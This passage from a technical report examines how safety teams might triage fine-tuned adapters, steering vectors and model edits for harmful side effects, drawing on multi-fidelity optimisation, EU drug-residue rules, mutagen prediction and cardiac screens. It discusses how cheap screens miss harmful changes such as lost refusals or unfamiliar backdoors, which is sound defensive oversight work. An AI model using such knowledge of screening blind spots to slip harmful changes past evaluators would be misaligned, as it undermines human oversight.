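Suppose a team has three adapters, with √β = 2, ζ = 4 points and γ = 4 points. It has no full evaluations of similar ones, so the accurate process gives each adapter a limit of 0 + 2 × 10 = 20 points.

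| Adapter | Quick-test forecast, ± 2 standard deviations | Limit from quick test | Lower of the two limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 ± 2 | 18 | 18 |
| B | 5 ± 10 | 19 | 19 |
| C | 2 ± 2 | 8 | 8 |

B has the highest limit, and its uncertainty of 10 is above 4, so the team gives B the quick test. Suppose the result changes B's forecast to 3 ± 2. B's limit drops to 9, so A now has the highest limit, at 18. A's uncertainty is only 2, so another quick test would add little, and the team gives A the full evaluation. C gets a full evaluation only if its limit becomes the highest.

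Kandasamy and colleagues prove that their method uses most of its accurate tests on candidates whose quick scores are close to the best possible result. The smaller ζ is, the fewer such candidates there are. In an illustration with one rough and one accurate function, the method found the maximum after four accurate measurements. But a safety team would rarely know ζ. Goyal and Daumé's vectors did far more damage under jailbreaks than on direct requests, which suggests that ζ can be large.

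Another family of rules divides the information a test should provide by what the test costs. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, choose the candidate and test with the highest value of

(expected reduction in entropy) / cost

Entropy here measures uncertainty about where the extreme value lies. Calculating it takes a computer, but a yes-or-no version can be done by hand. Suppose an adapter has an even chance of being harmful, which is one bit of uncertainty. A full evaluation that uses 20 units of the budget removes all of it, or 0.05 bits per unit. A one-unit quick test that gives the right verdict 80 percent of the time removes 0.28 bits, so it should come first. If it were right only 60 percent of the time, it would remove 0.03 bits, and the team should go straight to the full evaluation.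 The break-even accuracy for the quick test is about 63 percent.

### What a correlation is worth

The Kennedy–O'Hagan formula also limits how well a low-fidelity score can predict the full evaluation. If both results are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the scale factor ρ is the correlation between them. Because δ is independent of f_low, the variances add up as 1 = ρ² + var(δ). Knowing the low-fidelity score exactly therefore still leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance in the full evaluation unexplained.

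The last column below applies this to triage by giving the chance that an intervention with an exactly average predictor score is harmful, assuming normally distributed scores and a base rate of 5 percent.

| Correlation | Variance left | Standard deviation left | Chance of harm at an average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| 0.35 | 88% | 94% | 4.0% |
| 0.72 | 48% | 69% | 0.9% |
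| 0.9 | 19% | 44% | 0.01% |

The best advance forecast in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* achieved a correlation of about 0.35, which hardly changes what a team should believe about any one vector. Paul found a correlation of 0.72 between weight geometry and harmful compliance, which would be much more useful if it held up.

These published figures are rank correlations, but the formula needs Pearson correlations. For normally distributed scores the difference is small. A rank correlation of r corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 2 sin(πr/6), so 0.35 becomes 0.36 and 0.72 becomes 0.74. Paul's scores, however, were nearly yes-or-no and so far from normal. The sample was also only 24 adapters, which gives a correlation of 0.72 a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.87, so the variance left could be from 24 to 80 percent. Paul's ranking also reversed between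 kinds of altered adapter. A model with a single ρ for both kinds would average a positive relationship with a negative one, and its estimate of ρ could be close to zero.

### When a second source helps

Two groups of chemists published studies in 2024 on when the extra source is worth having. Judge, Mroz and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Chemistry*, compared multi-fidelity search with an ordinary search that used only accurate data. Multi-fidelity search did better on only two of their four problems, although they had expected the extra data to do no harm at worst.

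| Problem | Correlation | Cost of rough data, relative to accurate | Which search did better in a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional test function | 0.88 | 0.1 | Multi-fidelity |
| Six-dimensional test function | 0.76 | 0.1 | Ordinary |
| Porous materials for separating gases | 0.97 | 0.2 | Ordinary |
| Molecules for solar cells | 0.91 | 0.1 | Multi-fidelity |

Even these two wins are uncertain, since ordinary search did better on the solar-cell molecules when the researchers averaged five runs. They then varied the resources needed for the rough data and the correlation on the two test functions. Multi-fidelity search consistently beat ordinary search only when the rough data needed 10 to 100 times fewer resources and the correlation was above 0.9.

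In *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024) got better results by choosing favourable problems. On three real tasks where rough data cost 6.5 to 17 percent as much as accurate data, multi-fidelity search reduced the cost of finding a good candidate by up to 56 to 68 percent, depending on the task. For one of these tasks, predicting how easily an electric field distorts a molecule, they then made the rough data worse and raised its cost to half that of accurate data. The saving fell from 56 percent to 7 percent with one acquisition rule, and with another the search did much worse than a search using only accurate data.

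They recommend the method when the rough data cost less than a tenth as much and have an R² above 0.8. If R² is simply the squared correlation, this means a correlation of about 0.89, close to the threshold that Judge and colleagues set. No published predictor of harm from model changes is known to reach it on a realistic mix of changes. Even repeating the same measurement might not reach it, because repeated measurements of steering side effects correlated at only 0.79 to 0.89 when used to rank vectors.

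Static predictors easily meet the condition that the rough test use little compute. A team can therefore score every candidate instead of deciding which ones to score. It can add the score to each candidate's description, and the Gaussian process will learn how much it matters. Kandasamy and colleagues address the case where the rough test uses enough compute to need rationing. In a safety cascade, that would be the short behavioural test. Its correlation with a full evaluation could well be high, but nobody seems to have measured it across a mixed set of vectors, edits and adapters.

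A team could estimate the correlation from its own records, though it would need a fair number of full evaluations. If 30 interventions had both short-test and full-evaluation results, and the correlation between them was 0.9, the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.80 to 0.95. At the lower end, the short test would leave 36 percent of the variance in the full results unexplained, instead of 19 percent.

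### Rough tests that mislead

A rule that divides information by cost favours any test that is cheap enough, even one that reveals little. Zanjani Foumani and colleagues point out that such a rule may sample the cheapest source repeatedly and end up at that source's best candidate instead of the true best one. Some users prevent this by entering false costs, for example by changing a true ratio of 1000:50:1 to 1:0.5:0.1.

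Their own solution uses rough data only to explore, and accurate data to decide which candidates are best. The model also learns how far to trust each source. It gives every source a position on a map, and the correlation between two sources falls with the distance d between them, in proportion to exp(−d²). A source far from the accurate one is badly biased, and the team drops it before the search begins. In triage, the map might place a weight-based score close to the full evaluation for DPO adapters and far from it for steering-derived ones, but learning this would require full evaluations of both kinds.

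In *Robust Active Learning for More Efficient and Reliable Paths to Optimal Design*, Pehlivan Solak, Di Fiore and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of the bargain problem. They searched for a ship's hull with less resistance, using coarse and fine simulations. A coarse simulation took 57 percent as much computation as a fine one, far above the chemists' limit. A standard multi-fidelity rule used its entire search budget on about 81 coarse simulations and barely improved the hull. Searching with fine simulations alone reduced the resistance by 6.7 percent, and their new rule, MF-CAS, reduced it by 9.0 percent.

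MF-CAS never values a coarse simulation for its own sake. It first gives each design a potential, which is how far the design might beat the best one so far if the uncertainty broke in its favour. Then it removes the part of the uncertainty that a coarse run could resolve:

remaining uncertainty = √(total² − coarse part²)

Suppose a design looks 2 units worse than the best so far, with a total uncertainty of 10, of which the coarse part is 8. Its potential is −2 + 10 = 8. Without the coarse part, the uncertainty is 6 and the potential is 4. If the best alternative offers 5 for the same compute, that 4 falls 20 percent short. The rule runs the coarse simulation alone only if this shortfall exceeds the coarse run's share of the compute needed for both, here 0.57 / 1.57, or 36 percent. The shortfall is smaller than that, so the rule runs both if it picks this design. With a quick test that took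 a twentieth as much compute as the full one, the share would be under 5 percent, and the rule would run the quick test first.

The comparison used one hull and five runs per method, so the exact gain may not hold elsewhere. But all three searches used the same type of surrogate model and the same total budget, and the two multi-fidelity searches had the same rough data. Because of their different rules for choosing tests, one multi-fidelity search did better than ordinary search and the other did far worse.

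### Sorting every candidate

All these methods look for one extreme, but a safety team has to decide about every candidate. Suppose a team screening the three adapters counts a rise of more than five points as harmful. After B's quick test, the plausible range for each full result is the forecast, plus or minus 2 for uncertainty and 4 for the quick test's possible bias.

| Adapter | Plausible full result | Verdict at a five-point margin |
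|---|---|---|
| A | 6 to 18 | Harmful |
| B | −3 to 9 | Undecided |
| C | −4 to 8 | Undecided |

The optimiser would use its next full evaluation on A, the only adapter whose verdict is already clear, although B and C need it more. With these numbers, the quick test can justify releasing an adapter only if its forecast is below −1, which means the change seems to have made the model slightly safer. A quick test can clear changes that have no effect only if its possible bias and uncertainty together are smaller than the team's margin.

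*Level-set estimation* fits this task better. It tries to find all the candidates whose true value is above a threshold, and it concentrates tests on those not yet clearly above or below it. One multi-fidelity version, CLoVER, from *Contour location via entropy reduction leveraging multiple information sources* (2018), picks both the next point and the source to measure it with, taking into account the resources each source uses. According to *CAMERA*, though, a single-source method outperformed CLoVER on several problems.

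*Active search* aims instead to find as many positive cases as possible within a budget. *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (2021) extends it to tests of different accuracy, using a rule that accounts for the whole remaining budget. Chemical engineers told Hook, Hand and Whitfield (*Bayesian Screening*, 2020) that they similarly want to find all the top materials in a database, partly because some will be impossible to make. The researchers call this goal "mining" and approximate it by picking the candidate most likely to exceed a threshold.

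Their rule for choosing between a cheap and an expensive test is simple enough to try on adapters. Say a quick test costs 1 unit and a full evaluation 20. The most suspicious adapter that has already had the quick test has a 30 percent chance of being harmful. A new adapter has a 20 percent chance, and its quick test would raise that to 65 percent a quarter of the time and lower it to 5 percent otherwise. The team can fully evaluate the first adapter now, for 0.30 / 20 = 0.015 harmful adapters found per unit. Or it can run the quick test on the new one and then fully evaluate whichever looks worse, for

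(0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.30) / 21 = 0.018

The quick test is the better choice here. In simulated screens of 500 materials, Hook and colleagues found that the threshold rule missed the fewest top materials. A rule designed to find the single best material was the most successful at finding it in nearly all settings. The simulations favoured both rules because the algorithms knew the exact model that had generated the data.

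Hook and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the two tests are linearly related. In their model, the high-fidelity result can be any smooth function of the low-fidelity score and the candidate's description. This would suit a predictor such as the cosine with the refusal direction, where a strongly negative value is a warning but a value near zero means little.

The choice between level-set estimation and active search depends on what a team does with suspicious interventions. If it is willing to withhold an untested adapter that is 95 percent likely to be harmful, it should test the uncertain cases instead, as in level-set estimation. If it insists on proof of harm before giving up an adapter, active search is more suitable. Neither method removes the risk from the large group that looks safe. If a team releases 600 untested interventions that each have a 1 percent chance of being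 harmful, it should expect six of them to be harmful, however it chose which others to test. Both methods also treat the model's probabilities as correct, and a Gaussian process fitted to one kind of change may assign high confidence to wrong predictions about another.

### Searching for the worst failure

Optimisation is the right tool when one bad failure is enough to reject a candidate. Engineers call the search for such a failure *falsification*. Shahrooei and colleagues looked for conditions that would make a trained controller break its safety rules, such as letting a balanced pole tilt more than nine degrees. A robustness score measures the margin by which the controller stays within the rules, and a negative score means it broke them. They searched for the lowest score using an accurate simulator and a rougher one that needed a fifth as much computation. They tried two rough simulators,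 one with noisy sensor readings and one that rounded its numbers to two decimal places.

On three standard control tasks, the multi-fidelity search needed 10 to 24 percent fewer runs of the accurate simulator on average, and it found more failures for the same amount of computation than a search using only that simulator. But it didn't always find the worst failure. On the spacecraft-landing task, the lowest (worst) scores averaged −0.55 with the accurate simulator alone, compared with −0.49 and −0.36 when the search also used a rough simulator. A team might accept this if it only needs to know whether an adapter can fail, but it should be more careful if it needs to know how badly.

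For language models, the equivalent would be to search, within the evaluation of one intervention, for the prompt, attack or steering strength at which the changed model behaves worst. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a related decision in red-teaming, where testers try to provoke bad behaviour. With a fixed budget, they can write many test queries with a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 10 to 100 times fewer with the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper uses a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries from each model to forecast which will find the more dangerous query. The two often do about equally well, so a wrong forecast makes little difference.

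A short search found no published system that uses multi-fidelity optimisation to choose which model changes get a safety evaluation. The closest uses aim to improve performance. *Fine, I'll Merge It Myself* (2025) searches for good ways to merge several models into one, and its low-fidelity tests use fewer validation examples. *Data Mixture Optimization* (Yen, Siah and colleagues, 2025) searches for the best mix of training data, with small models and short training runs as the low-fidelity tests. In a simulator built from 472 real training runs, its method found the best mix at least 2.6 times as fast as the baselines.

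Their data also show how close a rough test has to be to the full one. They predicted how well models with a billion parameters would do on Wikipedia text. Adding results from 700-million-parameter models raised the R² from 0.75 to 0.96, and adding results from even smaller models didn't raise it further. A team that predicts harm in a large model by training a small one on the same data might see the same pattern, but misbehaviour may not change with size as smoothly as prediction error does.

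Other researchers use a surrogate to choose test questions for a single model. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen et al., 2025) shows that the surrogate can be smaller than the model under test and needs no updating as results come in. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2026) uses a Gaussian process whose covariances come from other models' results on the same questions. If models tend to fail questions 12 and 80 together, a failure on one raises the predicted chance of failing the other. On the benchmarks the paper examined most closely, the method often needed only one or two questions to estimate a model's overall error rate to within one percentage point, while the alternatives needed 8 to 65 times as many.

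*ProEval* also includes a form of level-set search for the questions a model will get wrong. On two reasoning benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 48 and 30 percent of the questions the search picked, compared with 17 and 7 percent of randomly chosen ones. Huang and colleagues tested this search only on reasoning. They used their safety datasets to estimate how often a model's judgements of toxic or unsafe content differed from people's, which doesn't measure whether the model will help with a harmful request.

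A developer who has evaluated dozens of adapters for the same base model has the kind of records this method needs, and using the method could make each full evaluation much less expensive. The records have to come from similar models. In one comparison, using badly matched models raised the estimation error up to 100 times, so Huang and colleagues group models by their past results and make no estimate if the new model's group has fewer than three members.

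The version that relies on past scores can miss new safety failures. If every earlier adapter refused a request, the scores for that request never varied, so its estimated variance is zero. The model then predicts with complete certainty that the next adapter will refuse it too. The search multiplies by this variance when it ranks requests, so the request gets a value of zero and the search has no basis for selecting it. The first adapter to comply with that request could therefore go unnoticed. A team using this method would need to add some randomly chosen requests, including ones that every previous model had refused.

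## How laboratories and regulators limit false negatives

Food laboratories and drug companies have run screens for decades, long enough to learn how they fail. They try harder to avoid misses when a miss would do more harm. For example, a food laboratory that misses a drug residue lets contaminated meat reach the shops.

### Drug residues in food

Antibiotics and other medicines given to farm animals can leave traces in meat, milk, eggs and honey. European countries test for these residues every year. In 2024, 0.13 percent of samples failed (629 of 493,664), according to *Veterinary drug residues in food*, a news item from EASVO, an association of state veterinary officers.

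Laboratories test samples in two stages, and the law sets a maximum miss rate for the first. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/808*, a laboratory may screen samples only with a method it has shown to have a "false compliant rate" of 5 percent or less. It must then check any suspicious result with a confirmatory method that can identify the substance with certainty, usually by mass spectrometry.

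The regulation is more lenient about false alarms from the screen and sets no maximum rate for them, though laboratories must run at least 20 clean samples to check for anything that might resemble the drug. It limits false alarms from the confirmatory method to 1 percent for banned substances and 5 percent for permitted ones. A false alarm from the screen only leads to another analysis, whereas one from the confirmatory method can lead to action against an innocent farmer.

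The wording of the 5 percent rule can mislead anyone who copies it. The regulation defines the error as the probability that a sample is truly non-compliant even though the result was compliant. Read literally, that is the false omission rate, and a laboratory could satisfy the rule by passing every sample without testing any, since only about 0.13 percent are non-compliant. The procedure for checking a method does measure the miss rate, because it starts with samples known to contain the drug. If every test in 2024 had missed exactly 5 percent of the non-compliant samples, about 33 would have passed, in addition to the 629 that the laboratories caught.

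### A trigger below the legal limit

To check a screening method, a laboratory adds known amounts of a drug to clean meat. It can test 20 such samples at each concentration and find the level at which no more than one in 20 (5 percent) passes as clean. That level is the method's *detection capability*, and for a permitted drug it must be below the legal limit. With so few samples, a method that actually misses 10 percent would still pass this check about 39 percent of the time.

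A laboratory can also calculate the detection capability from the noise in its measurements:

detection capability = trigger + 1.64 × standard deviation

The trigger is the reading at which the laboratory sends a sample for confirmation. If the true concentration is 1.64 standard deviations of measurement noise above the trigger, the reading will fall below the trigger 5 percent of the time. For example, if the legal limit is 100 micrograms per kilogram and the standard deviation is 15, a trigger of 75.4 would miss 5 percent of samples whose true concentration is at the limit.

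| Trigger | Detection capability | Samples at the limit that the screen misses | Legal samples at 60 that it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 74.6 | 0.04% | 75% |
| 75 | 99.6 | 4.8% | 16% |
| 90 | 114.6 | 25% | 2% |

A trigger of 90 is below the legal limit but breaks the rule, because noise would make a quarter of the samples exactly at the limit read below the trigger. A trigger of 75 just complies. The European Union Reference Laboratories' *EURL Guidance Document on Screening Method Validation* (2023) recommends setting the trigger at half the limit where possible. In this example, that almost eliminates misses at the limit but leads to many more confirmatory tests on legal meat.

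A safety team could use the same formula to decide how many prompts its short behavioural test needs. Suppose the team's margin for harm is five percentage points, and it knows from many runs that the original model answers 5 percent of harmful requests. A change exactly at the margin would raise this to 10 percent. With 100 prompts, the measured rate would then have a standard deviation of 3 points from chance alone. If the team flags any rise of 2.5 points or more, half the margin, the detection capability is 2.5 + 1.64 × 3 = 7.4 points. This is larger than the five-point margin, so the test would fail the European rule. It would need about 390 prompts to pass.

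This calculation covers only sampling noise. A food laboratory's two methods both measure the concentration of a drug, but a short test with plain requests doesn't measure how a model behaves under attack, and adding more prompts wouldn't change that.

### Known positives in every batch

A screening method can deteriorate after it passes the initial check, so with every batch of samples the laboratory also screens clean meat and meat to which it has added the drug at a concentration close to the trigger. The meat with the added drug is a *positive control*, which a working screen flags. A team screening model changes could likewise give each batch a positive control by adding an adapter that it knows to be mildly harmful. If the screen failed to flag that adapter, the team would have to investigate before releasing anything from the batch.

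Laboratories can make positive controls at any concentration. A safety team can similarly scale down a harmful adapter's weight change until the harm is just above the margin. But a deliberately made control may be easier to detect than an adapter that became harmful by accident. Food chemists face a similar problem because a drug mixed into meat may behave differently from one that has passed through a live animal. They can use meat from treated animals as a control instead. The equivalent for a safety team would be an accidentally harmful adapter, such as the one Guo and colleagues trained on 5,000 ordinary instructions, and every team should keep any that it finds.

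One screen can also be good at detecting some hazards and bad at others. Paula, Gondim and colleagues (2023), in *Critical Evaluation of Two Qualitative Analytical Approaches for Multiclass Determination*, tested two ways of preparing beef so that many drugs could be detected at once with a single instrument. At half the legal limit, one method met the 5 percent criterion for 43 percent of the drugs and the other for 34 percent. Neither worked well for aminoglycosides, a family of antibiotics. An average miss rate for all the drugs would have hidden these differences. A team that screens for lost refusals, sycophancy and insecure code likewise needs a separate miss rate for each.

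The regulation also limits how a laboratory can extend a method it has already checked. The laboratory can add a new drug after a reduced check, with perhaps half the usual number of samples, but generally only if the drug resembles those already covered. A change in the detection technique requires a full check. A similar rule for model changes would require at least a reduced check of the predictor for a new adapter rank, and a full check for a new base model or a new kind of intervention. This rule would have stopped a team from using Paul's DPO-trained classifier on steering-derived adapters without a full check.

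Repeating these checks takes time. Laboratories originally had until June 2026 to bring their older methods up to the 2021 standard. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/731* (2026) extended the deadline to the end of 2027 because many laboratories would not have finished. The delay matters little for the chemistry because drug molecules do not change, but a team that took six years to check a screen for model interventions would have replaced its base model several times in the meantime.

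The original 20-sample procedure covered only the case in which the chosen trigger let through 5 percent or less. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2052* (2024) added a provision for higher rates. A team would do well to decide in advance what it will do if its own screen fails, because adapters will probably be waiting for release by then.

### Predicting mutagens from their structure

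Food laboratories still test every sample they collect, but drug manufacturers can skip a laboratory test based on a prediction. Their practice is therefore the closest parallel to using a static predictor.

Drugs contain traces of other chemicals left over from manufacturing, and some of these may damage DNA. The standard laboratory check is the Ames test. Chemists take bacteria that can't grow without a certain nutrient, expose them to the chemical, and count how many mutate and start growing without it. Testing every possible impurity this way would be slow, partly because someone has to make enough of each one to test. ICH M7, an international guideline for drug makers, therefore lets a company begin with two computer models that predict the test result from the chemical's structure. One must use rules written by experts, such as a list of chemical groups known to react with DNA, and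 the other must be a statistical model fitted to past test results.

If neither model flags the impurity as a concern, the company can treat it as non-mutagenic without running the Ames test. An expert can review the predictions, which matters most when they conflict or are inconclusive. If concern remains, the company can run the test, and a negative result overrides the prediction. Otherwise, it can keep the impurity to a very low level, typically 1.5 micrograms a day for a drug that people take for life.

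The last option is useful for model changes too. A team that lacks the resources to evaluate a suspicious steering vector could use it at a lower strength or offer it to fewer people. But nobody has worked out a tolerable dose of a steering vector, whereas toxicologists have data from which to calculate one for a mutagen.

The ICH M7 guideline deals especially well with false negatives for chemicals unlike those in a predictor's training data. Every predictor has a *domain of applicability*, the range of cases similar enough to its training data for its predictions to be meaningful. A model trained without a certain type of molecule may miss that type's warning signs. Under ICH M7, a company can't count a chemical outside the domain as a negative prediction and has to assess it another way.

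Most of the published predictors for model changes return a score for anything. A team could give them a rough domain by measuring how little a new change resembles the examples behind the score. For TRACE, which fits an adapter's weight change with a mixture of harmful and harmless references, C and N, the part that the mixture can't explain, as a share of the whole, is

|ΔW − γ₁C − γ₂N| / |ΔW|

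The team could compute this value for known adapters that it hadn't used to build the references, and send any new adapter with a much larger value to the full evaluation, whatever its score. Nobody seems to have tested this method. It might catch an unfamiliar kind of backdoor, but not an adapter that had lost its refusals through ordinary chat training, because that adapter would be well inside the domain.

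The two models can still share mistakes, because both usually draw on the same public collections of Ames results. Both can miss a type of mutagen that is absent from those collections. Unlike the food regulation, ICH M7 sets no maximum miss rate. It relies partly on the expert, who often knows why a chemical group is dangerous and can compare the impurity with closely related compounds that chemists have already tested. An expert looking at the singular values of an adapter has much less evidence to judge by.

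The best-known failure in this area led regulators around the world to recall batches of valsartan, a blood-pressure drug, in 2018. The batches contained NDMA, a mutagen created by a change in the manufacturing process. Any of these models would have flagged it, but nobody had put it on the list of impurities to check. A team could miss a harmful intervention in the same way if it screens every adapter but doesn't count a new system prompt or a compressed copy of the model as a change.

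### Why drug screens tolerate misses

Drug companies that screen huge collections of compounds, by contrast, put more effort into removing false positives than into avoiding false negatives. *poolHiTS* (Kainkaryam and Woolf, 2008) describes the usual practice. Robots could test more than 100,000 compounds a day, but they tested each one only once because repeating the whole collection was too expensive. Chemists then chose which compounds to retest from those that looked active, called *hits*, so any active compound that the first test had missed was lost.

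Chemists concentrate on false alarms because these fill their hit lists and take time to check, whereas missed compounds create no further work. Only about one compound in 1,000 is active (Schierz 2009, *Virtual screening of bioassay data*). If a test wrongly flags just 1 percent of the inactive ones, a collection of 100,000 compounds produces about 1,000 false hits and at most 100 real ones. In six screens where Schierz could match the first results with the follow-up, 64 percent of the hits were false on average.

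Retesting only the hits also leaves almost no record of the misses. Demeulemeester, Blokken and colleagues (2018), in *Inhibitors of the integrase–transportin-SR2 interaction block HIV nuclear import*, screened 25,608 compounds for ones that would stop two proteins from binding, and found 409 hits. They retested these in duplicate and ran a *counterscreen*, a second test to detect compounds that merely interfere with the light signal the first test relies on, which left 98. Another counterscreen, on an unrelated pair of proteins, removed compounds that would disrupt almost any binding, and 23 became the first priority. This follow-up was careful, but it covered only the 409 hits, and the other 25,199 compounds got one test each.

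A safety team can't tolerate misses this readily, but it could still use counterscreens, such as a quick check for coherent text, which would have explained the false alarms from Paul's steering-derived adapters. The team should use such checks only to rule out a specific, known cause of false alarms, because every extra test that can overrule a flag adds another chance of releasing something harmful.

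### Counting what a quick test missed

In *Development and Validation of a Novel Leishmania donovani Screening Cascade*, Nühs, De Rycker and colleagues (2015) screened 15,667 compounds for drugs against a parasite that lives inside human cells. They took the rare step of running the whole collection through both a quick test on parasites growing on their own and a slower reference test that used infected human cells and a microscope.

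An older version of the quick test produced 378 hits, but only 83 (22 percent) worked in the reference test. Many of the others slowed the parasites' growth without killing them. Nühs and colleagues redesigned the test to detect only compounds that kill. The new version produced 138 hits, of which 67 (49 percent) worked in the reference test, and they recommend it as the better first screen. It probably is better for their purpose, since it more than doubled the share of real hits. But it found 16 fewer compounds that worked, so a safety team that judged its screens by the share of flags that turn out to be right would choose the version that misses more.

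The new quick test initially appeared to miss 280 of the 347 compounds that were active in the reference test, or 81 percent. However, the reference test was wrong about 170 of those 280, which had registered as active because they poisoned the human cells. The researchers retested the other 110, this time using the same maximum dose in both tests. Thirteen turned out to be inactive in the reference test, and the quick test now detected 43. The remaining 54 were real misses, all of them weakly active. If the 67 compounds that both tests originally detected are all truly active, the quick test missed 59 percent of active compounds at the original dose and would have missed about 33 percent at the higher one.

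A team that compares its screen with its full evaluation should expect some apparent misses to be errors in the full evaluation, and should read the answers before blaming the screen. It can also test at a higher dose, for example by running a steering vector at twice the planned strength or doubling an adapter's weight change, which might make a weak side effect large enough for a short test to detect. This would be the counterpart of a trigger at half the legal limit. As with the poisoned cells, though, too high a dose is a problem, because too much steering breaks the model and the judge may then report harm that wouldn't occur at normal strength.

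### Controls, repeats and a zebrafish screen

Laboratories usually test compounds on plastic plates with hundreds of small wells, and they reserve some of the wells for controls. Demeulemeester and colleagues used 64 of the 384 wells on each plate. From the controls they calculated the *Z′-factor*, which shows whether the test can tell a definite yes from a definite no. Nühs and colleagues used a version that a few odd wells can't distort:

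Z′ = 1 − 3(s₀ + s₁₀₀) / (m₀ − m₁₀₀)

Here m₀ and m₁₀₀ are the median readings for wells with no effect and with the full effect, and s₀ and s₁₀₀ are the spreads of the two groups. Each spread is 1.4826 times the median distance of the readings from their group's median, which equals the standard deviation if the readings are normally distributed. A perfect test has a Z′ of 1, and Nühs and colleagues rejected any plate with a Z′ below 0.5.

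The same formula works for a batch of model changes, using the absolute value of the difference. Suppose repeated runs of the original model answer 5 percent of harmful requests, with a spread of 1 point, and runs of a badly damaged adapter answer 40 percent, with a spread of 4. Then Z′ is 1 − 15/35 = 0.57, and the batch passes. For a mildly harmful adapter that answers 12 percent, with a spread of 2, Z′ is 1 − 9/7 = −0.29. A team that used only the badly damaged adapter as its control would conclude that the test was working, although a single run couldn't reliably detect the mildly harmful one. The parasite test similarly missed weak compounds despite an excellent average Z′ of 0.88.

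Repeating a test can make up for a poor Z′. *An automated high-resolution in vivo screen in zebrafish to identify chemical regulators* (Early, Marshall-Phelps and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for compounds that change the number of cells making myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, in young zebrafish. The fish varied so much that the ordinary version of Z′ for single fish works out at −2.3 even for one of the strongest compounds, which raised the average count from 42 to 72. The researchers tested each compound on 12 fish, expecting usable images of at least nine, and flagged 14 of 146 compounds. They later found that they would have missed six hits with six fish per compound, and 12 with three.

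Early and colleagues also included a compound they already knew to work, and the screen detected it in only one of two runs. The run that missed it took eight hours instead of four, and the fish kept growing as they waited for the microscope, so the counts probably became more variable. One of the newly discovered compounds had a significant effect in only one of three runs, although the effect was about the same size each time. The researchers recommend including a reliable positive control throughout every run. Without theirs, they would have had no reason to suspect that the slow run was missing anything.

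A stored model doesn't change, but the conditions of its evaluation do drift. For example, a supplier may update the judge model, or someone may change the sampling temperature. Including a mildly harmful adapter in every batch as a control would give some warning of such changes. But two runs are far too few to estimate a miss rate, and even if the screen detects the control every time, it may still miss other kinds of harm.

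Retesting can lead a team to dismiss a real effect. One compound raised the cell count by 56 percent in the screen but had no significant effect when the researchers retested it, so it looked like a false alarm. When they counted the cells by position, they found a clear increase at the front of the spinal cord and none at the back. Similarly, a model's overall refusal rate can look normal when a change weakens refusals for only one category of request, so a team should check the categories separately before dismissing a flag.

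Kainkaryam and Woolf propose mixing compounds as a less expensive way to repeat tests. In one of their designs, 110 compounds share 44 wells, with ten compounds in each well and each compound in four wells. The pattern of positive wells identifies an active compound even if one of the 44 readings is wrong. Screening 10,000 compounds this way takes about 4,000 wells and tests each compound four times instead of once.

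The design would probably fail for steering vectors, even though a team can easily add several at once. It guarantees the right answer only if a block of 110 contains no more than one active compound, which is very likely when three in 10,000 are active. At a base rate of 5 percent, a block of 110 interventions would contain five or six harmful ones on average. Interventions can also cancel each other out. If a vector that strengthens refusals hid the effect of one that weakens them, the team would release both.

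### A heart test that was too cautious

Some screens are so sensitive that they produce too many false positives. In the 1990s, doctors found that several common drugs, including the allergy medicine terfenadine, could occasionally cause a fatal heart rhythm. Most drugs that do this block a channel in heart cells, encoded by the gene hERG, that lets potassium out after each beat. Drug companies began testing compounds on this channel early in development. The test, called the *hERG assay*, is quick and needs no animals or patients. Under a common rule of thumb, the concentration that blocks half the channels should be at least 30 times the concentration expected in a patient's blood. This leaves a wide margin against missing a dangerous drug.

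The assay worked well as a safeguard, but blocking hERG doesn't always cause the dangerous rhythm. Verapamil, an old heart drug, blocks the channel at concentrations close to those in patients, yet very rarely causes that rhythm. It also blocks a calcium channel, and the two effects largely offset each other. A company that discovered verapamil today might well drop it after the first assay. Nobody knows how many safe drugs companies have rejected this way, because dropped compounds never reach patients.

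The problem came from treating a flag as a final result. The cut-off for flagging an intervention was chosen on the assumption that a false alarm leads to one unnecessary full evaluation. If developers learn to abandon any adapter that the screen flags, a false alarm means losing the whole adapter, and they will soon press for a higher cut-off. A sensitive screen is tolerable only if the full evaluation actually follows, and soon enough that developers wait for it.

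Regulators and companies responded by adding measurements instead of loosening the hERG test. Under the CiPA programme, which began in 2013, researchers measure a drug's effect on several channels and feed the results into a computer model of a human heart cell to see whether the effects offset each other. They can then check the prediction in heart cells grown from stem cells and in electrocardiograms from volunteers in early trials. The cosine with the refusal direction resembles the original assay because it measures one mechanism and leaves out anything that might compensate. But it lacks the assay's main strength, which is that most drugs that cause the rhythm do block hERG. Many of the steering vectors that made models comply with harmful requests had almost no overlap with the refusal direction.

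Even the hERG assay misses some dangerous drugs. Pentamidine, which treats a type of pneumonia, hardly blocks the hERG channel at the concentrations patients receive. Instead, it stops cells from delivering new channels to their surface. This effect takes hours to appear, so a test that lasts a few minutes doesn't detect it. Similarly, a short behavioural test could miss harm that appears only late in a long conversation.

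The CiPA researchers could build and check their model because experts had already sorted 28 drugs into high, intermediate and low risk, largely from years of experience with patients. They fitted the model to 12 of the drugs and tested it on the other 16. There seems to be no comparable set of steering vectors, edits and adapters whose harm independent groups have measured and agreed on. A team could start one with the interventions it has already evaluated, but the set would be tied to particular base models and would need replacing when those models were replaced.

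## Measuring and bounding the misses in a triage of model changes

A team that screens real adapters and vectors can find its screen's misses only by testing some of the changes it had decided not to test. If it tests none of them, its records will contain no misses, even if the screen missed some. A food laboratory can measure its screen's miss rate because it makes its own contaminated samples and so knows which ones the screen should catch.

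### A perfect score without an audit

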